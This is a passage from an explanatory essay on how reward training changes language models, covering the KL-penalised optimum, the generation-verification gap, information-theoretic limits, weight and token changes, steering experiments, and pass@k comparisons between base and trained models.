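where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[ p*(y) / p₀(y) ] + β log Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the first expression, and p₀ cancels:

β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[ p(y) / p*(y) ]

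The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, but the result is older than language models.

In the Australian example, with a reward of 1 for Canberra and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Answer | Old probability | Multiplied by | Product | New probability |
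|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | e⁰ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | e² = 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.76 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | e⁰ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Sydney is still six times as likely as Melbourne, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. All of the new policy's information about which answers are better comes from r, and everything else comes from the starting model. If mistaken raters gave the point to Sydney instead, the same formula would raise Sydney from 0.60 to 0.92.

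An answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities behave much the same way. With β = 0.5, an answer with a probability of one in a million rises to about seven in a million. To give it even odds against answers that score zero, β would have to be about 0.07.

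Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, or the beliefs held before seeing the evidence. The exponential of the reward acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the result of updating the prior on that evidence. This separates two ways that training can go wrong. The designers may have chosen a reward that defines the wrong target, or the training may have failed to reach the target.

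On this view, filtering the starting model's answers can produce the same new distribution as training. If a program keeps every "Canberra" that the starting model writes and a random 13.5% (e⁻²) of the other answers, then 76% of what it keeps will be "Canberra", as in the table. So at the optimum, a reward-trained model gives the same distribution of answers as its starting model with a filter, but without generating answers that are then discarded. This is the strongest mathematical support for the view that reward brings out what a model already had.

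However, the formula treats each prompt separately and assumes that the reward for every answer is available. A real model trains on some prompts and then has to answer others that nobody scored. If its answers to those improve, it has learned something from the scored prompts that applies to them, but the derivation doesn't show what it learned or how much.

Real training may also end up somewhere else, partly because developers often stop early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Another reason is that common algorithms change the balance between reward and penalty during training. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as the model settles on one answer. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows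 that the penalty then counts for less relative to the reward. In the Canberra example, the penalty's effective weight when the model is right 99% of the time is about a fifth of its weight at 50%.

Some recipes leave out the KL penalty. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for instance, uses GRPO without one. The optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, however little probability the starting model gave them. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and object to it even when the reward is perfect, partly because the spread of a model's answers carries information about its uncertainty. They conclude that RLHF owes its success to the penalty and not to reward maximisation. That conclusion was reasonable in 2022, when most rewards came from fallible reward models, but it fits less well where an exact check scores the answers and only one is right.

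The last obstacle is sampling. With β at about 0.009, the formula would give even odds to an answer that the starting model writes once in 10^50 attempts, but no training run would sample that answer.

### Why learning to judge first can help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle about RLHF, where people's comparisons reach the policy only through a reward model. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did. The policy's new answers don't add any either, because the reward model that scores them learned from the same comparisons. It would therefore seem better to fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

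Developers can do this with direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats the policy as a reward model, scoring an answer by the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it, usually relative to the starting model. Training adjusts the policy until the answers people preferred get the higher scores. DPO is *offline*, meaning the policy never generates new answers during training.

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under certain assumptions. The reward models and the policies must be able to represent exactly the same set of ways to score responses, and each stage of training must reach its exact optimum. When the objective includes a reference model, the network must also be able to represent the best policy. The first assumption has some basis in practice, because developers commonly build the reward model from a copy of the policy's network.

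In practice, online training with a reward model worked better than offline training directly on the human comparisons. The researchers trained models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 preference comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same optimiser and human data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the difference stayed roughly constant when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without any new human judgments.

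Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training improves on offline training. The usual argument for interactive training is that a learner practises recovering from its mistakes, but this doesn't obviously apply to a model that can't delete what it has written. If extra samples made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped, but nearly tripling the training data with newly scored prompts barely changed the win rate. More varied comparisons weren't essential either, since online training still improved on offline training when all the comparisons came from one policy.

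The explanation that survived is the *generation-verification gap*, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. In a maze, checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route from any starting point requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A learner can therefore pick up the checking rule from far fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that does well by that rule, which excludes the many policies that fit the recorded comparisons but do not do well by any simple rule. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Swamy and colleagues summarise the benefit as needing less data.

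This also explains why the two routes can be equivalent in theory but perform differently in practice. Turning a policy into a reward takes only a logarithm, but turning a reward into a policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem. A policy has to score each next token by how the whole answer is likely to turn out, as the Q-function does in Q-learning, while a reward model only has to score the finished text. When both were trained on the same comparisons, the reward model was better at predicting which of two new summaries people would prefer. The reward model's size made little difference to how well it picked the best of several summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy did almost as well, and much larger ones did no better.

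If the gap is the cause, removing it should remove the advantage. The researchers first cut the summaries to two words, which made writing one about as simple as judging one. Online training then improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. They next replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging by ROUGE-L in effect requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write it down. In this test online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline training still helped slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

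The two-word result is good evidence for the explanation. The ROUGE-L result is harder to interpret. A reward model without access to the reference summaries can't learn to score by them, and training on a poor reward model would fail whatever the cause of the usual advantage. The theory also predicts that the advantage should vanish with enough data, which these experiments were too small to show. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and their "online" training sampled the policy's answers once rather than continuously.

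Other studies have found the gap in different settings. *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts and tested them during training. The models could recognise a fact as correct well before they could produce it, at some points recognising facts far better than chance while producing almost none. With enough exposure the gap usually closed. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used comparisons between answers as the reward for tasks without an automatic check. The trained model beat its base model 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion, which fits earlier findings that the gap grows with model size. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), covers both Swamy and colleagues' explanation and a 2025 proof that methods using a verifier have a theoretical advantage over behaviour cloning.

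In this account, the reward model first learns from human choices, by supervised learning, to assess finished work. Reinforcement learning then fits the policy to those assessments. The policy learns to write better summaries, and so gains judgment in the sense of choosing better outputs, but the reward model could already evaluate summaries before the policy wrote any.

The data-processing inequality allows this because it limits information, not usefulness. For example, a set of axioms already implies all its theorems, but mathematicians still have to work them out.

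### The base-model barrier

The data-processing argument no longer applies when an automatic check supplies the reward, because running tests on a new program can reveal information that was not in any training data. But the model still has to write a passing program first, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculated how many attempts this can take in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*.

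One theoretical analysis uses a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the final layer. Each prompt has one correct answer, N tokens long, and each token is one of k possibilities. The reward is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. A *reward query* is one submission of an answer for scoring. If the base model writes the correct answer with probability α, making that answer reliable takes a number of queries that grows roughly as 1/α. Reward works well if α is one in a hundred. If the base model is only guessing, α is 1 in k^N, or one in 10^20 for 20 tokens with ten possibilities each.

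The analysis extends from single prompts to an overall error rate by ranking all prompts by how likely the base model is to solve them. A developer who wants an error rate of 5% can fail on the hardest 5%, so the number of queries needed for reward training depends on the base model's chance of solving the prompt at that cutoff, which the researchers call the *likelihood quantile*. The number is manageable when that chance is reasonable, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the answer when the cutoff falls among prompts on which the base model is guessing. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns from such rewards needs exponentially many queries there.

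Better pretraining does not offer an easy way around the barrier. In the worst case, any pretraining method with too few examples to reach a given error rate leaves the base model guessing at that point in the list. With enough examples, the base model would already be close to that error rate, and reward could add little.

If the checker reports after every token whether the answer is right so far, the learner can try tokens until one is accepted and then move on to the next position. This takes at most about N × k queries instead of k^N, or 200 instead of 10^20. The base model can also be much less capable, since it only needs a fair chance of producing the right next token given a correct beginning.

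An experiment with artificial data matched the theory. The answers were 128 tokens long, and for four of the 32 types of prompt the base model's chance of success was below one in a trillion. With a reward for the whole answer, the success rate on these four types stayed near zero throughout training and the overall error stopped falling. With step-level rewards, their success rate rose and the error kept falling. The researchers also drew 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from both the base and the post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model. The post-trained version did better over most of the range, but neither version produced a correct answer on the hardest problems. This is weak evidence that training added nothing there, because 64 attempts are too few to distinguish a zero chance of success from one in a thousand.

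Patel's view that imitation makes good answers common enough for reward to reinforce them is close to a theorem in this setting. But a worst-case result has to allow for prompts so different that solving some doesn't help with the rest. Real problems share methods, so a model that learns to check its algebra on easier problems may become able to solve a harder one that it had never solved. Its probability of solving that problem at the start of training then no longer applies. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that reward for final answers can't be relied on to take a model far beyond its starting point, but not that it never will.

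Step-level rewards avoid the barrier but require a more capable checker. A demonstration shows the learner the right token, and a step-level checker lets it find that token by trial and error, so both depend on someone already knowing what a good next step is. A program can confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from the last, but not that the line helps complete the proof. Deciding whether a half-finished research project is on the right track itself takes judgment. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume accurate step-level rewards and leave open how a system could learn them. Swamy and colleagues' account suggests that this will be hard, because scoring an unfinished answer requires predicting how it will turn out, and that prediction is what made the policy harder to learn than the reward model.

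## How much reward training changes a model

Reward training usually gives a model one score for a whole answer, while pretraining lets it learn from every token. Some researchers have used this difference to estimate how much reward can contribute, and others have compared models' internals before and after reward training.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses bits to compare the two kinds of training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from one token of text. The preceding text makes most tokens fairly predictable, so Ord puts the limit at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.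 As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its roughly 10^13 tokens of training text, and again gets 3 bits per token.

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 12,000 tokens or more on a competition problem, so it was learning less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an AI agent writes about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour or two, so it would learn less than one bit per million tokens. He concludes that reward on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computing.

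Even one bit is the best case, and it requires a model that passes half the time. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the verdict is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

while showing the model the right answer would give it −log₂ p bits.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass-or-fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
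| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The information is spread unevenly across attempts, which the averages don't show. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, a success provides about 10 bits and a failure about a thousandth of a bit. In batches of a hundred attempts, about nine batches in ten contain no success, and the model learns almost nothing from them.

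These low figures apply only when a long answer receives a single verdict. On-policy distillation and AlphaZero's search both give a learner much more information, because they provide a target at every step of its own attempts.

Ord gives several reasons not to rely too heavily on his own numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either source. Partial credit could raise the limit for reward. The bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is of little use, while success or failure at a task always matters for that task. He guesses that reward teaches narrow skills in depth and that the shortage of information causes a lack of breadth. DeepMind's early Atari programs fit this pattern, because training on one game usually interfered with learning another. If he is right, any judgment a model gets from reward should be good in the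 subjects it trained on and carry over poorly to others.

### What the bits are about

Some AI researchers argue that imitation supplies nearly all of a language model's ability. They count "bits of selection", the number of times that training doubles the chance of success. In one made-up example, a model that picks tokens at random would succeed once in 10^100 attempts. Imitation raises its chance to one in a thousand, which is a factor of 10^97, or about 322 doublings. Reward then raises it to 90%, which is a factor of 900, or just under 10 doublings. By this measure, imitation accounts for about 97% of the improvement.

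The arithmetic is correct, but many of the 322 bits come from choosing a model that picks tokens at random as the starting point. Learning only to spell and form sentences would account for a large share of them, and the model still couldn't do the task.

Improved reliability also registers only slightly on this measure. Raising the success rate on a single step from 90% to 99.9% counts as 0.15 bits. Over a task with 100 such steps, the same improvement raises the chance of finishing from about one in 38,000 to 90%, which counts as 15 bits. Those who make the argument accept that reward matters a great deal in practice, but their claim is about where the ability came from.

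They also point out that models still reason in mostly readable English. Rewarding the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so they would expect a thoroughly reshaped model's reasoning to become harder to read. This is fair evidence that reward training doesn't completely transform a model, but it is weaker evidence about judgment, because a model could keep writing the same kinds of sentences while choosing between them by better standards.

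The opposing argument is that what the bits are about matters more than how many there are. Models sometimes improve noticeably within ten updates, which would be hard to explain if the number of bits were what mattered. To predict a page about a software bug, a model has to predict the writer's spelling, jokes and choice of examples, almost none of which affects whether the bug gets fixed, whereas every bit of a pass-or-fail reward is about whether it got fixed. But a few bits of reward are enough only when the base model can nearly do the task already.

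Defenders of reward training add that it beats fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, even though fine-tuning computes a loss at every token. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only new information is which answers the developers kept, again at most one bit per answer. Fine-tuning on successes also discards anything the model could have learned from its failures.

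Another objection is that a small amount of information can have a large effect. Reversing the sign of a chess program's evaluation changes one bit, but it makes a program that played to win play to lose, with its knowledge of openings intact. It may take few bits to specify a goal or a habit of checking one's work, and very many to specify the contents of an atlas. If judgment is more like a habit than a store of facts, a stage of training that supplies a tiny share of the information could still supply the judgment.

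This objection shows only that reward *could* be the source, since human writing also contains goals and examples of people checking their work. Counting bits can't settle which is the source, for the same reason that the data-processing inequality couldn't. But the counts do lead to a testable prediction that reward training should leave most of a model unchanged.

### Which weights move

Early measurements seemed to confirm this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared each parameter of published models before and after reward training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters did not change. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to more than 8,000 steps of reward training, 86% stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

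The changed parameters were spread across nearly all parts of the network. In two cases the researchers repeated the training from the starting model, updating only those parameters. This produced almost the same model, which scored slightly better (72.2% against 69.8% on one set of mathematics problems).

Later work traced much of this pattern to rounding. Models usually run in a number format called bfloat16, which stores only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its own size before the stored value changes, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Large steps make reward training unstable, so developers keep them small, and a typical update moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 would need about 26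 such updates in the same direction before its stored value changed. In experiments on five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of parameters received a non-zero update at each step, but about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Path Not Taken* by taking larger steps, which removed most of the sparsity. Both groups cite an experiment in which training entirely in a more precise format also removed it. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the comparison of published models using a method suited to bfloat16. Reward training left 36% to 92% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

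The two lowest figures for reward training, 36% and 38%, came from models based on a 1.5-billion-parameter network that NVIDIA had trained for an unusually long time on a broad mix of tasks. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that the unchanged share falls as reward training continues. Most of the early measurements may therefore reflect short training runs as much as the use of reward.

Reward training and supervised fine-tuning still differ in how much they change a model, but part of the difference comes from step size, because developers generally use larger steps for supervised fine-tuning. Another part may come from the training text. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same sparsity with DPO, which never scores new answers, and with supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers. They suspect the main cause is training on text close to what the model already writes. If they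 are right, training on such text changes a model little, with or without a reward.

The location of the changes is more informative than their number. Zhu and colleagues compared five reward-training runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. The runs changed many of the same parameters. In one part of the network, the overlap was 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes also tended to fall outside the directions in which each layer acts most strongly, which supervised fine-tuning altered more. Reward training seems to leave the model's main structures in place and make its changes around them.

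If useful adjustments lie that close to the base model, even random changes might produce some. Researchers have tested this by making many copies of a base model, adding different random noise to each copy's weights, and taking a majority vote of the copies' answers. The results came close to those of reward-trained models. Random noise contains no information about mathematics, so the ability to produce the correct answers must have come from the base model.

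However, voting can itself improve accuracy, so a fair comparison would let copies of the reward-trained model vote too. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If copies of a model are asked for Australia's capital and answer Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 30%, a vote makes Sydney nearly certain, while rewarding the right answer would train the model to answer Canberra.

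### Which tokens change

Changes in output are easier to interpret than changes in weights. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team took solutions written by reward-trained models and compared the next-token probabilities of each trained model and its base model at every position. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the problems came from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. SimpleRL, a reward-trained version with tight limits on how far each update could move it, had almost the same probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions. DAPO, a version with looser limits and no KL penalty, still did at more than 83%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed the probabilities at many more positions.

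The team then tested whether the few differences accounted for the higher scores. The base model wrote each solution, except that the reward-trained model chose the next token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. The team also ran the reverse experiment, with the base model choosing tokens in the trained model's solutions.

| AIME 2024 | Who writes | Tokens swapped per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
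|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

A few dozen to a few hundred token choices were therefore enough to create or destroy the whole gain. The tokens that ruined a solution mostly looked reasonable to a human reader. Where the trained and base models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL.

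Inspection and the counts of information both indicate that the change is small. Going from 8% to 45% is only about two and a half doublings, and the trained model gets there mostly by reordering options that the base model already ranked highly. But the experiment needed the trained model at every step to find where the two models differed. The base model could write more than 90% of a good solution only because the trained model supplied the choices at the difficult points.

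### When rather than how

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines the knowledge the trained model uses at those points. The group includes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. They studied nine pairs of models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each with a base model and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models were made by reward training the base model directly. Four were made by distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The last, QwQ-32B, had supervised fine-tuning followed by reward training.

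The method has three steps:

1. A small network sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into between 5 and 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each type, the researchers look for a direction in the *base* model's internal state that produces it. Adding this direction while the base model writes makes it more likely to write that type of sentence.
3. The base model then solves new problems. Wherever its next token would differ from the reasoning model's, the reasoning model's internal state determines which type of step is due, and the program adds the matching direction.

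If the base model already has all the moves and lacks only the knowledge of when to use them, this hybrid should do nearly as well as the reasoning model. For the four reward-trained pairs, it closed an average of 76% of the gap across three sets of mathematics problems, with steering at 5% to 12% of tokens. For the other five pairs, it closed about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

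The contrast is clearest at 32 billion parameters, where the reward-trained and distilled models started from the same base model and ended with similar scores. On a standard set of 500 problems, the base model scored 61%, the reward-trained model 96% and the distilled model 97.5%. Steering the base model with directions and timing from the reward-trained model raised its score to 82%. Steering it with those from the distilled model raised its score to only 66%.

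Control experiments on two of the reward-trained pairs tested the parts of the method separately. Choosing the type of step at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

However, for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter reward-trained models, the hybrid closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder sets of problems, so timing explains perhaps half of what reward taught them there. The researchers trained the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the directions may contain some of what that model had learned. They acknowledge that the poor result for distilled models could mean that their search failed to find the right directions. All the evidence comes from mathematics and from models far smaller than today's best. A base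 model whose pretraining text included worked reasoning, as Olmo 3's did by design, may also have learned the reasoning moves by imitating models that had already been trained with reward.

### Whether good timing is judgment

Knowing when to use a skill is much of what people mean by judgment, so "when, not how" doesn't imply that reward adds little, though people often read it that way. If two doctors know the same tests and treatments, the better one is the one who orders the right test at the right time. Similarly, a model that learns when to backtrack, and solves more problems as a result, has gained judgment in the sense of choosing better outputs, even though the base model could already write "wait, let me check that".

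Whether the model has also become better at assessing work depends on what triggers its backtracking. It could learn to look back every few hundred tokens, or after any long equation, and score higher because a second look sometimes catches a mistake. The amount of backtracking is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of better assessment. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that, in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, adding a single direction to the model's internal state increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced backtracking. Another direction did the same for expressions of uncertainty, so a researcher can make a model express more doubt without making its doubts better founded.

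In a control experiment, Venhoff and colleagues steered the models at random positions. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than with no steering. Its gain had depended on making the moves in the right places, which suggests that something in the reasoning model was tracking the state of the solution. The 32-billion-parameter model still recovered 28% of the gap when steered at random positions, so part of its gain came from making such moves, regardless of where.

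A more direct test would be to insert an error into one of two copies of a half-finished solution and see whether the model backtracks more often in that copy. The base model should take the same test. It may notice the error and continue anyway, because published solutions seldom include the author's false starts and a good imitator leaves them out too. In that case the base model could already assess the work, and reward would have taught it to act on the assessment.

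### One axis for "good" and "true"

Timing of this kind needs some internal signal that things are going well or badly. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for such a signal and found one that seems to serve several kinds of judgment. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fine-tuned chat model, whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its internal state just before it answered. They calculated the direction in which those states varied most. In a middle layer, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation, and a statement's position along it correlated strongly with the model's answer (0.89).

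The direction also affected judgments unrelated to abortion. Pushing the model's state along it made the model rate news headlines as more positive. When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, its states for statements it judged true and statements it judged false separated along almost the same direction. Lu and colleagues call this direction the *valence-assent axis*, where valence is how good or bad something seems and assent is agreement that a claim is correct.

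Pushing the model hard enough toward false answers changed its reasoning as well as its verdict. To defend the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it argued that *i* comes before *h* in the alphabet. Similar effects appeared in all eight models tested, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

"One axis" is a slight exaggeration. The correlation of 0.995 between the "good" and "true" axes in the main model measures how similarly they arrange the same set of statements. The directions themselves correlate at only 0.64. *Value Entanglement* (2026) also finds that some models mix up moral value with grammatical or economic value. A general sense of pleasant and unpleasant didn't account for the confusion with grammar, and it was a possible factor in the confusion with economic value in only 8 of the 19 models that showed it.

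The axis also tracks what a model agrees with more closely than what is true, so it is only as accurate as the model's answers. In the smallest model, which got only 69% of the alphabet questions right, a state's position on the axis predicted the model's own answer almost perfectly but the correct answer much less well.

Whether reward training creates this axis is unknown, because Lu and colleagues tested eight fine-tuned models and no base models. They think the axis probably forms in pretraining, because human writing tends to connect what is true with what is good and what people agree with. They think RLHF may then refine it. Researchers could check this with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. If the base model already has the axis and reward only strengthens its influence on the answer, the trained model would become more decisive without becoming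 better at telling true from false. To show that reward improved the judgment itself, researchers would need to find that the axis separates true statements from false ones more accurately after reward training than before.

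## Whether the base model could already produce the answers

If reward training mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, the base model should sometimes solve the same problems, given enough attempts. Researchers have tested this by sampling hundreds or thousands of answers to each problem from models before and after reward training. Much of the debate over this question began with one unusual model.

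### Self-checking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by reward directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, and ignored the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions also grew much longer, and the model began to interrupt itself with "wait" and rework earlier steps. DeepSeek called one such interruption an "aha moment" and presented the behaviour as having emerged from reward alone.

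In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it already wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero made such remarks more often, but solutions that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. GRPO also divides each answer's update by the answer's length, which may explain part of the growth in length. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

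DeepSeek's own appendix gives similar evidence. The base model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, with many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The developers say this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reward could select the good ones. The base model could therefore have learned by imitation to check its own work, but this doesn't show whether it could also have produced the correct solutions.

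### How pass@k curves can cross

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. Researchers normally draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. The chance that k answers picked at random from those n include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

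Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test on 1% of its attempts. After reward training, it solves 90% of the problems on 80% of its attempts and never solves the other 10%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 90% |
| 230 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but the base model can solve every problem, including the tenth that the trained model no longer can.

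Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR led their starting models at one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This pattern held across mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem depending on the test. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its RLVR-trained version at 128 attempts.

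They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 similar problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
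| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with little loss. Over the next 300 steps, the score rose only three points with one attempt per problem and fell more than four points with 256 attempts.

The trained models seldom solved anything that their starting models could not. In one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve.

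Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did not have this limit, since demonstrations, unlike rewards, can teach a model answers it never gives on its own. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts tested.

### Why trained models lose some solutions

Reward training makes a model's answers less varied. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, drew 32 answers to each problem from several models and found that the final answers were more concentrated after reward training in every comparison. In some models, the choice of individual tokens nevertheless became less predictable. Such a model may word its solutions in more ways but still reach the same answer.

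Sharpening, which concentrates probability on a model's most likely answer, raises accuracy when that answer is right and lowers it when it is wrong. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 90% of the time and another 5% of the time. Sharpening would push the first rate close to 100% and the second close to zero. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends preserving variety on problems near the limit of the model's ability, while allowing sharpening on easy ones.

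Simple ways of restoring variety have not closed the gap. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random until its output was as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems at large k. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. This is surprising if the penalty's main benefit is to preserve the starting model's variety.

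### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. A high pass@k on such a test could therefore come partly from guessing, and a model with more varied answers would benefit more from this.

To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them for the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On a test of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a whole set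 of tests.

These hand checks covered few difficult problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more by having another language model read the solutions. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning before the answer) and the final answer are correct. By this measure, a reward-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is especially useful because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier tests the difference was small, and on Minerva there was no improvement.

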